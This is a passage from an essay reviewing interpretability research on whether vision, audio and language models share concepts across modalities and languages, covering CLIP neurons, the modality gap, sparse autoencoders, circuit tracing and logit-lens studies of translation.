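| Map that forgets spelling (Materzyńska and colleagues) | 49.4 → 77.2 | 56.7 → 50.4 |
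| Silencing 8 heads, smallest model (Hufe and colleagues) | 53.9 → 85.0 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| Suppressing reading heads, average of five models (Liu and colleagues) | 45.6 → 82.4 | 81.5 → 80.5 |

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) locate such heads without training a dictionary. They report that silencing these heads also helps larger models that use CLIP's image encoder to answer questions about pictures.

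These findings change how we should think of the spider unit, although they may not fully apply to it, because it belongs to a convolutional encoder with no such heads in its earlier layers. If that encoder also processes written words and pictured objects along largely separate routes, the spider unit is a place where those routes meet. It might then resemble the neuron for cars and cats' heads, with two detectors feeding one output. But the spider unit's triggers belong to the same topic, so it makes sense for the rest of the network to treat them alike.

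The hub-and-spoke model predicts separate routes that meet late, but an amodalist expects them too, since people also need to recognise a written word before they can understand it. The results do count somewhat against one version of the grounded reading, in which the printed word works mainly by activating a record of what spiders look like. In that case, the image encoder should match words with scenes better than it does, and it should be harder to remove one without damaging the other.

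### The gap between the encoders

The agreement between a photograph and a typed caption crosses modalities, unlike the spider unit's response to a photograph and a printed word. CLIP was trained to produce this agreement, so the important question is how it does so.

In 2022 Liang and colleagues showed that a photograph of a spider and the caption "spider" receive quite different vectors. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, writing that image vectors and text vectors lie in two separate cones, or bundles of similar directions. This separation, called the modality gap, is so complete that a flat boundary can divide all the image vectors from all the text vectors.

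A made-up example shows how CLIP can match pictures with captions despite the gap. Suppose vectors have three entries, one for spiders, one for crabs, and one that is positive for images and negative for text.

| Input | Vector |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a spider | (1, 0, 1) |
| Photograph of a crab | (0, 1, 1) |
| Caption "spider" | (1, 0, −1) |
| Caption "crab" | (0, 1, −1) |

The inner product of the spider photograph with the caption "spider" is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and with the caption "crab" it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so the correct caption scores higher. But the inner product of the spider photograph with the crab photograph is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the spider photograph is closer to the crab photograph than to the word "spider". The third entry lowers every caption's score by the same amount, so it never changes which caption scores highest. Training that only compares captions with one another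 therefore does not penalize it.

Such models need not have this gap. In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2024) built a variant with a smaller gap and better performance on several tasks. Its two encoders share parameters, and its training pushes items of the same modality apart. Closing the gap in a trained model is harder, and according to Dhimoïla and colleagues, most earlier attempts made the model worse at matching images and text.

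The gap seems to count against the amodal reading, because a format that belongs to no modality should not reveal which modality an item came from. But in the example above, the first two entries are the same for the photograph and the caption. An amodalist could say that these entries are the symbol and the third is a label recording the item's modality. A grounded theorist would expect the difference between the vectors to also include details of how spiders look. To decide between these descriptions, we need to separate the vectors into their components.

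### Features shared by both encoders

Several groups have done so with sparse autoencoders, and their results appear to conflict. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) trained one autoencoder on the final outputs of both encoders and sorted its features by whether images, text or both activate them. Most features counted as cross-modal, partly because the method assigns a feature to one modality only if its score lies more than one standard deviation from the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the features would count as cross-modal regardless of the network.

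Papadimitriou and colleagues had found nearly the reverse in 2025, with most features responding only to images or only to text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, explain how this could happen even if both encoders represent the same things. They trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for pairs in which one feature tends to be active for a photograph when the other is active for its caption. One such pair responds to baseball. The two features would point in the same direction if the encoders represented baseball identically, but their cosine similarity was only 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees, where 90 would mean no similarity.

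Lee and colleagues found such differences in all four models they studied, even for the pairs most reliably active together. They also proved that an autoencoder with enough capacity reconstructs its inputs best by giving each direction its own feature. A shared concept with two directions then appears as two features, one for each modality. Some of the measured angle may come from the method, because autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting points often produce rather different dictionaries.

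Dhimoïla and colleagues reached a conclusion more favorable to shared features. They assumed that a concept common to both modalities should be active with the same average strength in each, and they trained the autoencoder with a small added reward for representing an image and its caption in the same way. In six models, the features that responded to both modalities then accounted for all of the agreement between images and text, while the features specific to one modality accounted for the gap between image and text representations. Removing the single-modality features closed the gap without harming performance.

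An autoencoder rewarded for finding shared features could find them even where none exist. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The reward made no difference when the two modalities used different directions for the same concept. When they used identical directions, the reward raised the accuracy of recovering the pattern of activity from 0.29 for an ordinary autoencoder to 0.52. So the reward does not seem to create shared features, though recovery was still far from complete.

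The two studies may be describing the same geometry. Suppose the image direction for baseball is √0.58·s + √0.42·u and the text direction is √0.58·s + √0.42·v, where s, u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Their inner product is then 0.58, as Lee and colleagues measured for the image and text directions. One dictionary could contain these directions as two features 55 degrees apart, while another could contain a shared feature s and the remainders u and v. Both would reconstruct the vectors equally well.

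Whether the remainder u is the same for every image matters for the three readings. If baseball, policemen and spiders all had the same u, it would only mark the input as an image, and the amodalist's description would fit. If each had its own u, the image vector would contain something specific to how that thing appears in pictures, which would fit the grounded reading. Dhimoïla and colleagues find some of both. A few strong features are constant markers of modality and explain most of the gap, but others carry information specific to one modality, such as how a photograph is cropped.

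They found that CLIP can still match images with captions after losing all of these features. This is the best evidence from CLIP for a supramodal representation, but it is weaker evidence for an amodal one. Captions rarely mention details such as the exact curve of a spider's legs, so a model can find the right caption without them, even if thinking about spiders requires them.

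## Images and sounds inside language models

CLIP brings pictures and words together only in the outputs of its two encoders, but most language models that accept pictures do so much earlier. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a vector. A small network called an adapter then converts those vectors into the kind of input that the language model takes for words. The same layers of the language model process both the converted vectors and the words of a question. Sound can enter in much the same way.

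A model can process pictures, sounds and words in the same layers but represent them differently. A layer could represent a spider in one direction when the input is a picture and in another when it is a word. Even if the states are the same, different components might compute them. We therefore need to ask both whether pictures, sounds and words lead to the same states and whether the model processes them in the same way.

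### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary trained only on text, so the feature's response to a picture is more informative than a similar finding in CLIP. The dictionary has no features reserved for images, so a picture can activate the bridge feature only if the image state points partly along a direction learned from text. For the same reason, the dictionary can't show how much of the image state lies outside the directions it learned.

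How strongly a picture activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature also matters, since text that activates it weakly usually has nothing to do with the bridge. One suggestion in the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* is to ignore activations below about half of a feature's maximum. The same cut-off would make sense for pictures.

Anthropic also measured the distance between features by comparing the neurons they draw on. The features near the bridge feature included ones for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. None of these looks much like a bridge. If the feature mainly recorded the bridge's appearance, its neighbours would probably be other bridges (there may be some, since Anthropic names only a few examples). But a wholly arbitrary symbol would have no meaningful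 neighbours. The neighbours Anthropic names are related by topic, like the things CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds to, as the statistical reading predicts.

When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. The published example, a text question with a text answer, shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but not that the model relies on it when someone asks about a photograph of the bridge.

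### Pictures in a model that trained only on text

Anthropic built Claude 3 Sonnet to accept pictures, so its training may have aligned pictures with text. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a system in which this could not have happened, because its language model, GPT-J, was trained only on text and its image encoder, BEIT, only on pictures. Both stayed fixed while a single linear layer between them was trained on captioned photographs to turn BEIT's output into input for GPT-J.

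Schwettmann and colleagues compare this system to Molyneux's blind person who gains sight. The system is more like the newly sighted children after they had some time to learn, because its linear layer must be trained on captioned pictures before the system can describe anything.

The linear layer does not seem to translate pictures into words for GPT-J, for example by turning a picture of a horse into something close to the word "horse". When the researchers looked up the five tokens nearest to each image vector, those tokens fitted the picture no better than tokens near random vectors. Both sets scored 19.2 on a CLIP-based measure of fit, while nouns from human descriptions scored 27.9.

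The translation happens inside GPT-J. To find the neurons responsible, Schwettmann and colleagues gave each neuron the score

g = z · ∂y/∂z

where z is the neuron's activation on the image and y is the logit of a noun in the caption. The score is high if the neuron is strongly active and a small change in its activation would have a large effect on the noun. They then passed the output of each high-scoring neuron through GPT-J's last step, as the logit lens does with a whole layer. One neuron that detects horses in pictures favoured the words "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

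Deleting the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4 per cent of the total, reduced the noun's probability by 80 per cent on average. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers made little difference.

GPT-J had acquired these neurons before it received its first image, so a neuron can link a picture with the right word without the model being trained on both modalities. But the experiments measured only how the neurons respond to pictures and which words they promote, so they do not show that reading "horse" activates the horse neuron. The words "racing" and "ridden" also suggest that this neuron represents a topic rather than the concept HORSE.

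Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used a similar design to study whole image states instead of single neurons. They joined a fixed CLIP image encoder to a fixed Gemma 2, Google's language model, again training only a linear adapter. Since the language model did not change, they could use sparse autoencoders that others had trained on its text activations. If an image state consists of the features the model uses for text, an autoencoder should reconstruct it accurately from a few features, and the descriptions of those features should fit the picture.

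All three signs converged at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the reconstruction was worse, more features were active, and GPT-4o judged that the features' descriptions matched the pictures less often. Venhoff and colleagues avoided the logit lens because it detects only content that is already in the form of output words, which is rare in early layers.

Part of this late match may arise because Gemma's layers learned to turn the state at every position into a next-token prediction. They do the same at image positions, so they may produce something word-like whatever they receive. That would explain why the states become easier to reconstruct, but not why the features match what the picture shows.

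### Replacing a colour with a word

According to the semantic hub hypothesis, which borrows its name from the hub-and-spoke model of the brain, language models represent inputs with similar meanings close together in their middle layers, whatever form the inputs take. For pictures and captions, the hypothesis of Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, predicts that

similarity(picture, its own caption) > similarity(picture, another caption)

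In two models, LLaVA and Chameleon, 1,000 photographs were on average more similar to their own captions than to other captions. The same held for 1,000 sound clips and their labels, such as "duck quacking", in the audio model SALMONN. Unlike CLIP, these models were not trained specifically to make matching items similar. But this test is easy to pass, because a picture can be closer to its own caption than to other captions and still be much closer to other pictures, as the modality gap shows.

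Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to LLaVA as it processed images of a single colour. At the best layer, the correct colour word ranked first in the whole vocabulary for slightly more than 20 per cent of patches. This is far above chance, but most patches produced another word.

One experiment tested whether a model uses this similarity by showing Chameleon images containing two colours. From a chosen layer onwards, the states of all patches of one colour were replaced with a vector computed from words: the output vector of a new colour word minus that of the old one. In an image of red and blue, for example, this might turn the red patches into "green". The model was then asked which two colours it saw. At the best layer, it named both the new colour and the untouched one in over 80 per cent of 48 cases. If the intervention had only made "green" more likely everywhere, it should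 have spoiled the answer about blue as well.

Even so, the correct answer was the word that the researchers had inserted, so later layers might copy "green" from the patches into the answer without treating it as a colour in the picture. Wu and colleagues tried harder questions, such as which country's flag has the two colours, but Chameleon could not answer those even without an intervention.

Their experiment with SALMONN avoids this problem. They played it animal sounds and asked whether each animal was a mammal. They added the difference between the representations of two words, such as "owl" minus "dog", to the model's states for a mammal's sound, and the answer shifted from yes towards no. The opposite change shifted it towards yes. Neither word is the answer, so the model must have combined the inserted word with information about which animals are mammals. Its later layers can therefore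 use content from a word at a position that normally holds sound. The experiment doesn't show whether sounds produce such content by themselves.

### A lion in the sound and a wolf in the caption

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, in which an audio encoder feeds a 48-layer language model. When the model was given a clip of an animal roaring, "lion" ranked high across the middle layers at the audio positions, and the model correctly chose "lion" from the printed options. When it was given only its own caption of the clip instead of the sound, "lion" ranked high almost nowhere except at the printed option, and the model answered "wolf".

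This suggests that the model does not answer questions about sounds by first putting them into words, at least not the words of its caption. The sound was enough to identify the right category, but the caption left out details needed to do so. Across 1,000 clips, answers based on the sound were correct 7.6 percentage points more often than answers based on the caption.

The logit lens can mislead because some words score higher than others whatever the input. Fan and colleagues therefore kept the question and options the same and changed only the sound. In the middle layers, the lens gave the right option in 40.0 per cent of cases with the real clip, 32.2 per cent with a different clip from the same category, and 21.8 per cent with silence. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The audio comes before the question, so the printed options could not have affected the results at the audio positions.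 However, the real clip scored less than eight points above the other clip, so the lens recovers a clip's specific content only some of the time.

The researchers also took ten clips for which the model answered correctly with the sound and incorrectly without it. At the audio positions, they copied the model's states from the run with sound into the run without it. Copying the early layers restored all ten correct answers, copying the middle layers restored nine, and copying only the last fifth of the layers restored none. By then the information had already moved from the audio positions to the text positions.

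The lens found words from several languages. On one music clip they included "music", "música", "Musik" and the Chinese "yīnyuè", although the clip and the question were in English. The Chinese word ranked first at least once in 30 per cent of music clips but in only 6 per cent of other clips, so it does not simply score high on every clip. If the model's internal state were in no particular language, one would expect the lens to find several translations at once, since it can show the state only as words.

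Spoken input was a disadvantage when it conveyed nothing beyond the words. Fan and colleagues examined 87 trivia questions that the model answered correctly in writing but not in speech. The answer could be read from the middle layers for 83 per cent of the written versions and 62 per cent of the spoken ones. Some difference was expected because they chose questions on which speech failed, but the result shows that a spoken question does not always lead to the same state as the written one.

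Fan and colleagues picked many of the most striking clips by hand, including the roar. The comparison with silence is better supported because it used 140 clips and gave a similar result in a second, differently built model from the same family.

### Eyes in keyboard characters and code

Some features in Anthropic's Claude models respond to an eye in a sentence, in a face made of keyboard characters (ASCII art), and in SVG, a code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) calls these features cross-modal, but every input is text, as with the "eye" feature that Beckmann and Queloz cite. In SVG, an eye is a line of code that gives the centre, radius and colour of a circle. The model receives that line as characters, just as it receives a sentence, and nothing turns the code into a picture.

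The response is still more impressive than a response to synonyms, because code for a black circle does not mention eyes, and Tarng and colleagues had removed all comments and labels. The character @, which stands for an eye in the ASCII face, activates the eye feature only after a few characters that form the top of a head. Similarly, an SVG circle activates it only after a larger circle that could be a face. So the feature responds to a shape's role in the drawing rather than to a particular token.

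The order of the code also affects which features respond. In a dog drawn by a person, the line of code for the nose came before the lines for the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. This move should not visibly change the drawing, since the nose and eyes do not overlap. But Claude processes text from beginning to end, so when it reaches the nose it can use only what came earlier. It may still represent the layout, because a person who heard the shapes read out one at a time would not recognise the nose at first either.

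When the researchers moved the curves of another dog's mouth away from its eyes, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. As with the spider neuron's response to Spider-Man, this could be a mistake or a correct response to something broader, such as a red, rounded shape listed soon after a pair of eyes.

Features can also change what the model draws. Tarng and colleagues used ordinary sentences to identify a "say smile" feature, then pushed it in the negative direction while the model was copying a smiling face in SVG. The model drew a frown, or a straight mouth at half the strength. Features that make the model produce a word worked better than features that respond to the word in the input. This fits poorly with the amodal reading, in which the model should use a single symbol both to recognise smiles and to produce them. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results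 as preliminary.

### Different components for pictures and text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied which components of a model perform a task. They gave three models five tasks, each in an image version and a text version. In one task, the model counted the bananas in a picture or the word "banana" in a list. For each version they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserves over 80 per cent of the model's performance when the activations of every other component are replaced with those from a different prompt.

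The circuits for pictures and text overlapped by only 18 per cent on average. Nikankin and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of shared components by the number that occur in either circuit, then correcting for chance. This is a strict measure, since two circuits of 100 components each that shared 30 would score about 18 per cent before the correction (30 of 170 distinct components).

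Overlap was close to zero at the picture or list positions. It was 12 per cent at the question positions, even though the wording was almost the same in both versions, and 38 per cent at the last position, where the model produces the answer.

Different components can still do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the picture circuit's components at the question positions with those of the text circuit, then did the reverse. Performance hardly changed, either then or when they swapped the components at the last position. But when they swapped the components that process the picture or the list itself, performance fell to the level of randomly chosen components. Because these swaps exchange components and not the states inside them, they show that either set can do the later processing, but not that a picture and a list deliver the same content in the same format.

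Image states become more similar to the matching text states with each layer, but by the time they are most similar, the question positions have already collected most of the information they will use. Nikankin and colleagues therefore recorded the image states from later layers and inserted them into earlier layers in a second run. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap between the picture and text versions. The same change usually helped the text versions less, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

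The benefit was 17.8 points for one model's judgements of a scene's mood, but at most 2.4 points for facts about people and landmarks. The researchers chose the pair of layers that worked best in each case, which may have inflated the average gain.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced how features influence one another in Gemma 3, a later Google model that accepts pictures, and also found separate processing. Features that combine how a thing looks with what it means appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Even in later layers, some features tracked appearance and responded similarly to sea otters, seals and beavers. By Barsalou's test of similarity, these features are evidence against purely arbitrary symbols.

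Yang and colleagues also gave Gemma 3 a picture of the sum 1 + 2. Visual features for the numeral 3 became active in the middle layers, although the picture contained no 3. This is the closest result so far to the re-enactment that grounded cognition predicts, because a visual feature is active for something that is not in the picture. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in such tasks they can't easily tell features that carry out the calculation from features that represent its result. A clear test of re-enactment also needs a text-only question, and this prompt was a picture of numerals.

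The researchers also showed that visual features affect the model's answer. They gave Gemma 3 a picture of Mars, suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and activated those for Earth. The model's answer changed to Earth. They judged the result by inspection, as in most of their experiments, and human experts had grouped the features by hand.

### Shared content in the format of text

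These studies place the meeting of pictures or sounds with text at quite different depths.

| Study | Evidence of a match with text | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Neurons that add a suitable word | Mostly layers 5 to 10 of 28 |
| Fan and colleagues | Answer more readable with sound than with silence | From about 12 per cent of the way through 48 layers |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text features that describe the picture | Around layer 18 of 26 |
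| Yang and colleagues | Features that combine appearance and meaning | From about layer 20 of 34 |

The two results come from different models and different measures. A few neurons can add the word "horse" to a model's internal state long before text features account for most of it. If image and text representations merged gradually, that would produce both results. It would also explain why Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap where the model processes the picture and considerably more where it produces the answer.

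Separate processing of pictures and text is compatible with a shared symbol, as are CLIP's separate routes for written words and objects. The low overlap at the question positions is harder to explain if the concepts are amodal, because if the picture and the list had produced the same symbols by then, one would expect the same components to handle the question. The successful swaps suggest that several components can do this work, so the low overlap does not rule out shared symbols, but it makes them less likely at that stage.

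The content that pictures, sounds and words come to share may also be in a text format. This is almost guaranteed in the experiments with frozen language models, because the adapter could succeed only by producing inputs that a text model could use. Wu and colleagues found more generally that the shared space is easiest to read in the language that dominated a model's training. If the format is textual, a shared representation of "spider" would be a text representation that pictures can also activate. Internal states for sounds that resemble words in several languages at once are evidence against a format tied to English, but not against one that the model learned from text.

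Inserting later image states into earlier layers improved the models' answers, which fits this explanation because it made text-like states available sooner. But Nikankin and colleagues concentrated on tasks in which the models did better with text. They suggest that models might do better with images on tasks such as visual navigation. If making the image states more text-like reduced accuracy on those tasks, that would be evidence that the models use visual detail that the shared format does not preserve.

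## Features shared across languages

If a model represents pictures and sounds in the same format as text, that format could be specific to one language, most likely English, or shared by several. Researchers test this by giving the model the same task in different languages and moving parts of its internal state from a run in one language to a run in another.

### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. Each version stops after an opening quotation mark, just before the opposite of "small", so the next word should be something like "big" in English, "grand" in French or "dà" in Chinese.

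The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to follow the computation. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes the model's activity with a few features from a large dictionary, which here contained 30 million. But it learns to reproduce what the model's neurons compute from their input, so researchers can trace how some features activate others. They draw these influences as a graph, leaving out the weak ones. The graph is a hypothesis about the model, which they test by changing the features in the model itself.

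The graphs for the three languages have the same outline.

1. Early layers assemble words from tokens. The French word "contraire" takes several tokens, which together activate features that respond in many languages.
2. At the word "small", "petit" or "xiǎo", features for small size become active.
3. At the last position, features for antonyms become active in the middle layers. Together with the features for small size, they lead to features that promote words for "large" in many languages.
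4. Meanwhile, other features at the last position track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text. They cause the model to choose a word in that language.

Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the graphs, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs. So the model seems to use the same groups of features in each language but rely on partly different members of each group.

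Lindsey and colleagues then replaced each part of the computation separately. First, they suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". The model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. Next, they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, also taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Finally, they replaced the features that track the language, and the model gave the right answer in a different language.

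The swaps are good evidence that the languages share these features. If the model had separate antonym features for French and English, features from an English prompt should have had no useful effect on the French sentence, or should have produced English words. The synonym features had to be six times as strong as in the original prompt, which is unnatural. But they began to work at a similar strength in all three languages, roughly four times the original, as expected if they acted on the same mechanism.

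The method worked well on only about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried, and they chose to present successes. It also misses a crucial step in this example, because the antonym features seem to work partly by changing what the model's attention heads attend to, and the method treats the attention patterns as fixed.

Lindsey and colleagues also ran a broader test, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions of a paragraph by the number active in either, and compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle layers were more widely shared. This test does not depend on choosing prompts that suit the method.

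Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. Anthropic concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale. This is plausible, since a larger model may be better at finding what texts in different scripts have in common. However, comparing two models can't show which of their differences is responsible.

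### Moving a concept between translation tasks

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied when a model settles on a concept and a language during translation. They gave Meta's Llama 2 two prompts, each with five worked examples. One was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the model's state at the last token of the book prompt into the same place in the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. The version they studied most has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

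| Layer at which they copied the state | Most likely answer to the lemon prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying the model's state at an early layer from one translation prompt into another doesn't change the output. From layer 12, the copied state contains the output language but not yet the word to translate, so the model translates the second prompt's word into the first prompt's output language. This order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall in which models determined the content before the language.

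This experiment never produced the Chinese word for "book". To get it, the researchers copied the states at the end of the German word itself, from a chosen layer onwards. The model translated "book" into Chinese as long as the copying started by layer 15.

This could mean that the copied state contained a concept independent of German. But it could also mean that the state contained a specifically German version of the concept, and that the model had a separate procedure for translating German into Chinese. To distinguish these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from five prompts, in which the word appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state is the sum of a shared concept c and a part l that depends on the language, the average is

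c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅)/5

Averaging the model's internal states across five languages made the correct Chinese word more likely than using the state from a single prompt. If concept and language were inseparable, blending the languages should have made the correct word less likely. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the benefit came from the variety of languages.

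Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so some of the benefit could have come from a state that already contained the Chinese word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers inserted averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition in English or French, using source prompts that did not contain the language of the answer. The model's definitions matched dictionary definitions about as well as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word directly.

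The improvement also suggests that a single word's state contains more than the concept and a general marker of the language. If it contained only these, averaging should have made little difference. The German word "Schloss", for example, means both "castle" and "lock". Averaging its state with that of the Spanish word for "castle" would strengthen the intended meaning and weaken the other. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. Their results support a shared component that the model can use on its own, but not the stronger claim that "book" and "Buch" lead to the same state.

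Averaging helped in all five of the other models for which the paper reports this test, including Aya 23, whose developers trained it specifically to be multilingual. But all the concepts were simple. The definition experiment used 200 picturable words, so it provides no evidence about abstract concepts such as DEMOCRACY. The experiments also did not cover concepts that belong mainly to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

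### Grammar in 23 languages

A language model might share concepts of things across languages but represent grammar separately for each one. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested this with 23 languages and two models, Aya 23 and Llama 3. For each language and grammatical property, such as past tense or plural number, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the property from the activations of a middle layer. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

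For some properties, the overlap of these features across languages was about one half, by the same measure that Lindsey and colleagues used. For two languages, that score would mean that about 21 of the 32 features were the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. On average, two different properties had only about 14 per cent of their cross-language features in common, so these features are not just general detectors of grammar. Masculine gender and singular number had 41 per cent in common, probably because many adjectives and pronouns mark both at once.

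Deleting every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the accuracy of the probes for Llama 3 to 61 per cent, which is close to chance. Two languages is a lenient threshold for calling a feature multilingual, but deleting only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, so a small number of broadly shared features account for most of the drop.

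A probe shows what information researchers can extract from a model, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues raised the activation of single features while models translated between English, German and French. This often changed the intended property and rarely changed the others. In tests on more natural sentences, raising a past-tense feature changed the English translation of a Turkish sentence about television news from "is showing" to "showed". Raising a feminine feature made a German translation refer to Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, as a woman. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough, and strong changes sometimes produced nonsense.

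The prime minister's change of sex shows that a feature for grammatical gender can also affect what a sentence says about a person. For most nouns, though, gender is a property of the word, not the thing it names. The moon is feminine in French and masculine in German, so a concept MOON shared by both languages has to leave gender out. The model must still use the correct gender to write "la lune" or "der Mond". It could represent gender in separate features or add it near the end, when it produces the words.

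Brinkmann and colleagues compare these models with bilingual people, who often use similar brain regions to process the syntax of both languages. The overlap depends partly on when people learned their second language and how well they speak it. The evidence from models is more precise, because two languages could use the same brain region but different neurons within it.

### Is the shared space English?

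All these results are compatible with a model that translates everything into English internally. If Llama 2 converted the German, Dutch and Russian words for "book" into a state for the English word, averaging those states would work just as well, and features from an English prompt would also work in a French one.

Llama 2 is a good model for testing whether a network uses English internally when it works in other languages, because about 90 per cent of its training text was English and only 0.13 per cent Chinese. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to each layer while the model translated words, repeated them or filled in gaps in sentences. When it translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, neither the English nor the Chinese word for "flower" had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of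 the English word then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it only in the last few layers. They found this pattern in all three sizes of the model.

However, Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2 works with concepts whose directions happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, and do not conclude that it translates into English first. They measured how closely the model's states align with the directions that the output step uses for words, relative to how closely those directions align with one another. In the largest model, this relative alignment stayed at about 20 per cent for 70 of the 80 layers and rose to 30 per cent only as Chinese overtook English. The logit lens therefore does not show most of what a middle layer represents.

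A made-up example shows how the lens could decode a state that belongs to no language as English. Suppose vectors have three entries. The first represents flowers, the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the third has no effect on the output. The English word "flower" has the output vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the Chinese word "huā" has (0.6, −0.8, 0). The lens scores each word by its inner product with the state.

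| Layer | State | Score of "flower" | Score of "huā" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (0.3, 0, 0.95) | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Last | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The middle state has a zero in the entry for language, but "flower" still scores higher because its vector has more of the concept in it. The English bias in this example is real, but it lies in the relation between the concept and the words. The model never has to produce an English word before producing the Chinese one.

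The model's vocabulary may also contribute to the apparent detour through English. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese words that were each a single token. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of its English equivalent, or earlier. In the other languages, the English word's probability usually rose first. Only 13 per cent of the Russian words and 43 per cent of the German ones were single tokens, and the lens is less effective at detecting words that are split into several tokens.

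Lindsey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lisa Schut and colleagues as evidence that models favour English representations. Their view of Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to Wendler's. They think its middle features are truly multilingual but that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" tend to promote the English word directly, while words in other languages depend more on additional language-specific features. The English quotation mark promotes the English word mainly by suppressing features that would otherwise suppress it.

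### Models trained without English

If shared features depend on English, they should disappear in a model trained without it. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20 to 90 per cent. They also trained one model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

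They gave each feature a multilingual score based on how evenly its activity is spread over the languages. If p is the share of a feature's activity that falls in one language, the score for five languages is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅) / ln 5

A feature that responds only to French scores 0, one that responds equally to French and German scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score, weighted by how often each feature was active, rose towards the middle layers and fell again near the end. This happened with every share of English in the training data, and also in the model trained without English. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern.

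Harrasse and colleagues conclude that shared representations arise from the architecture and do not require a dominant language. Some evidence suggests that a dominant language is unnecessary, but it comes from one small model. The evidence does not establish that the architecture is responsible, because every model was trained on texts that describe much the same world, which could also produce shared features.

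The paper's terminology has also caused some confusion. The abstract refers to shared representations, but much of the paper calls them a "pivot language". A pivot language is normally a real language used as an intermediate step in translation, as when an interpreter translates from Estonian to Chinese through English. The model trained without English has shared features but no obvious language of this kind, so "shared representations" is the better term.

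These results are compatible with Wendler's. The multilingual score measures which languages activate a feature, while the logit lens measures which words a state promotes. A feature could respond equally to five languages and still promote English words most strongly. Harrasse and colleagues found that features for other languages overlapped more with English features as English's share of the training data increased. A shared space seems able to form without English, but the dominant language in the training data can shift the space towards itself.

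### Does the answer depend on the probe?

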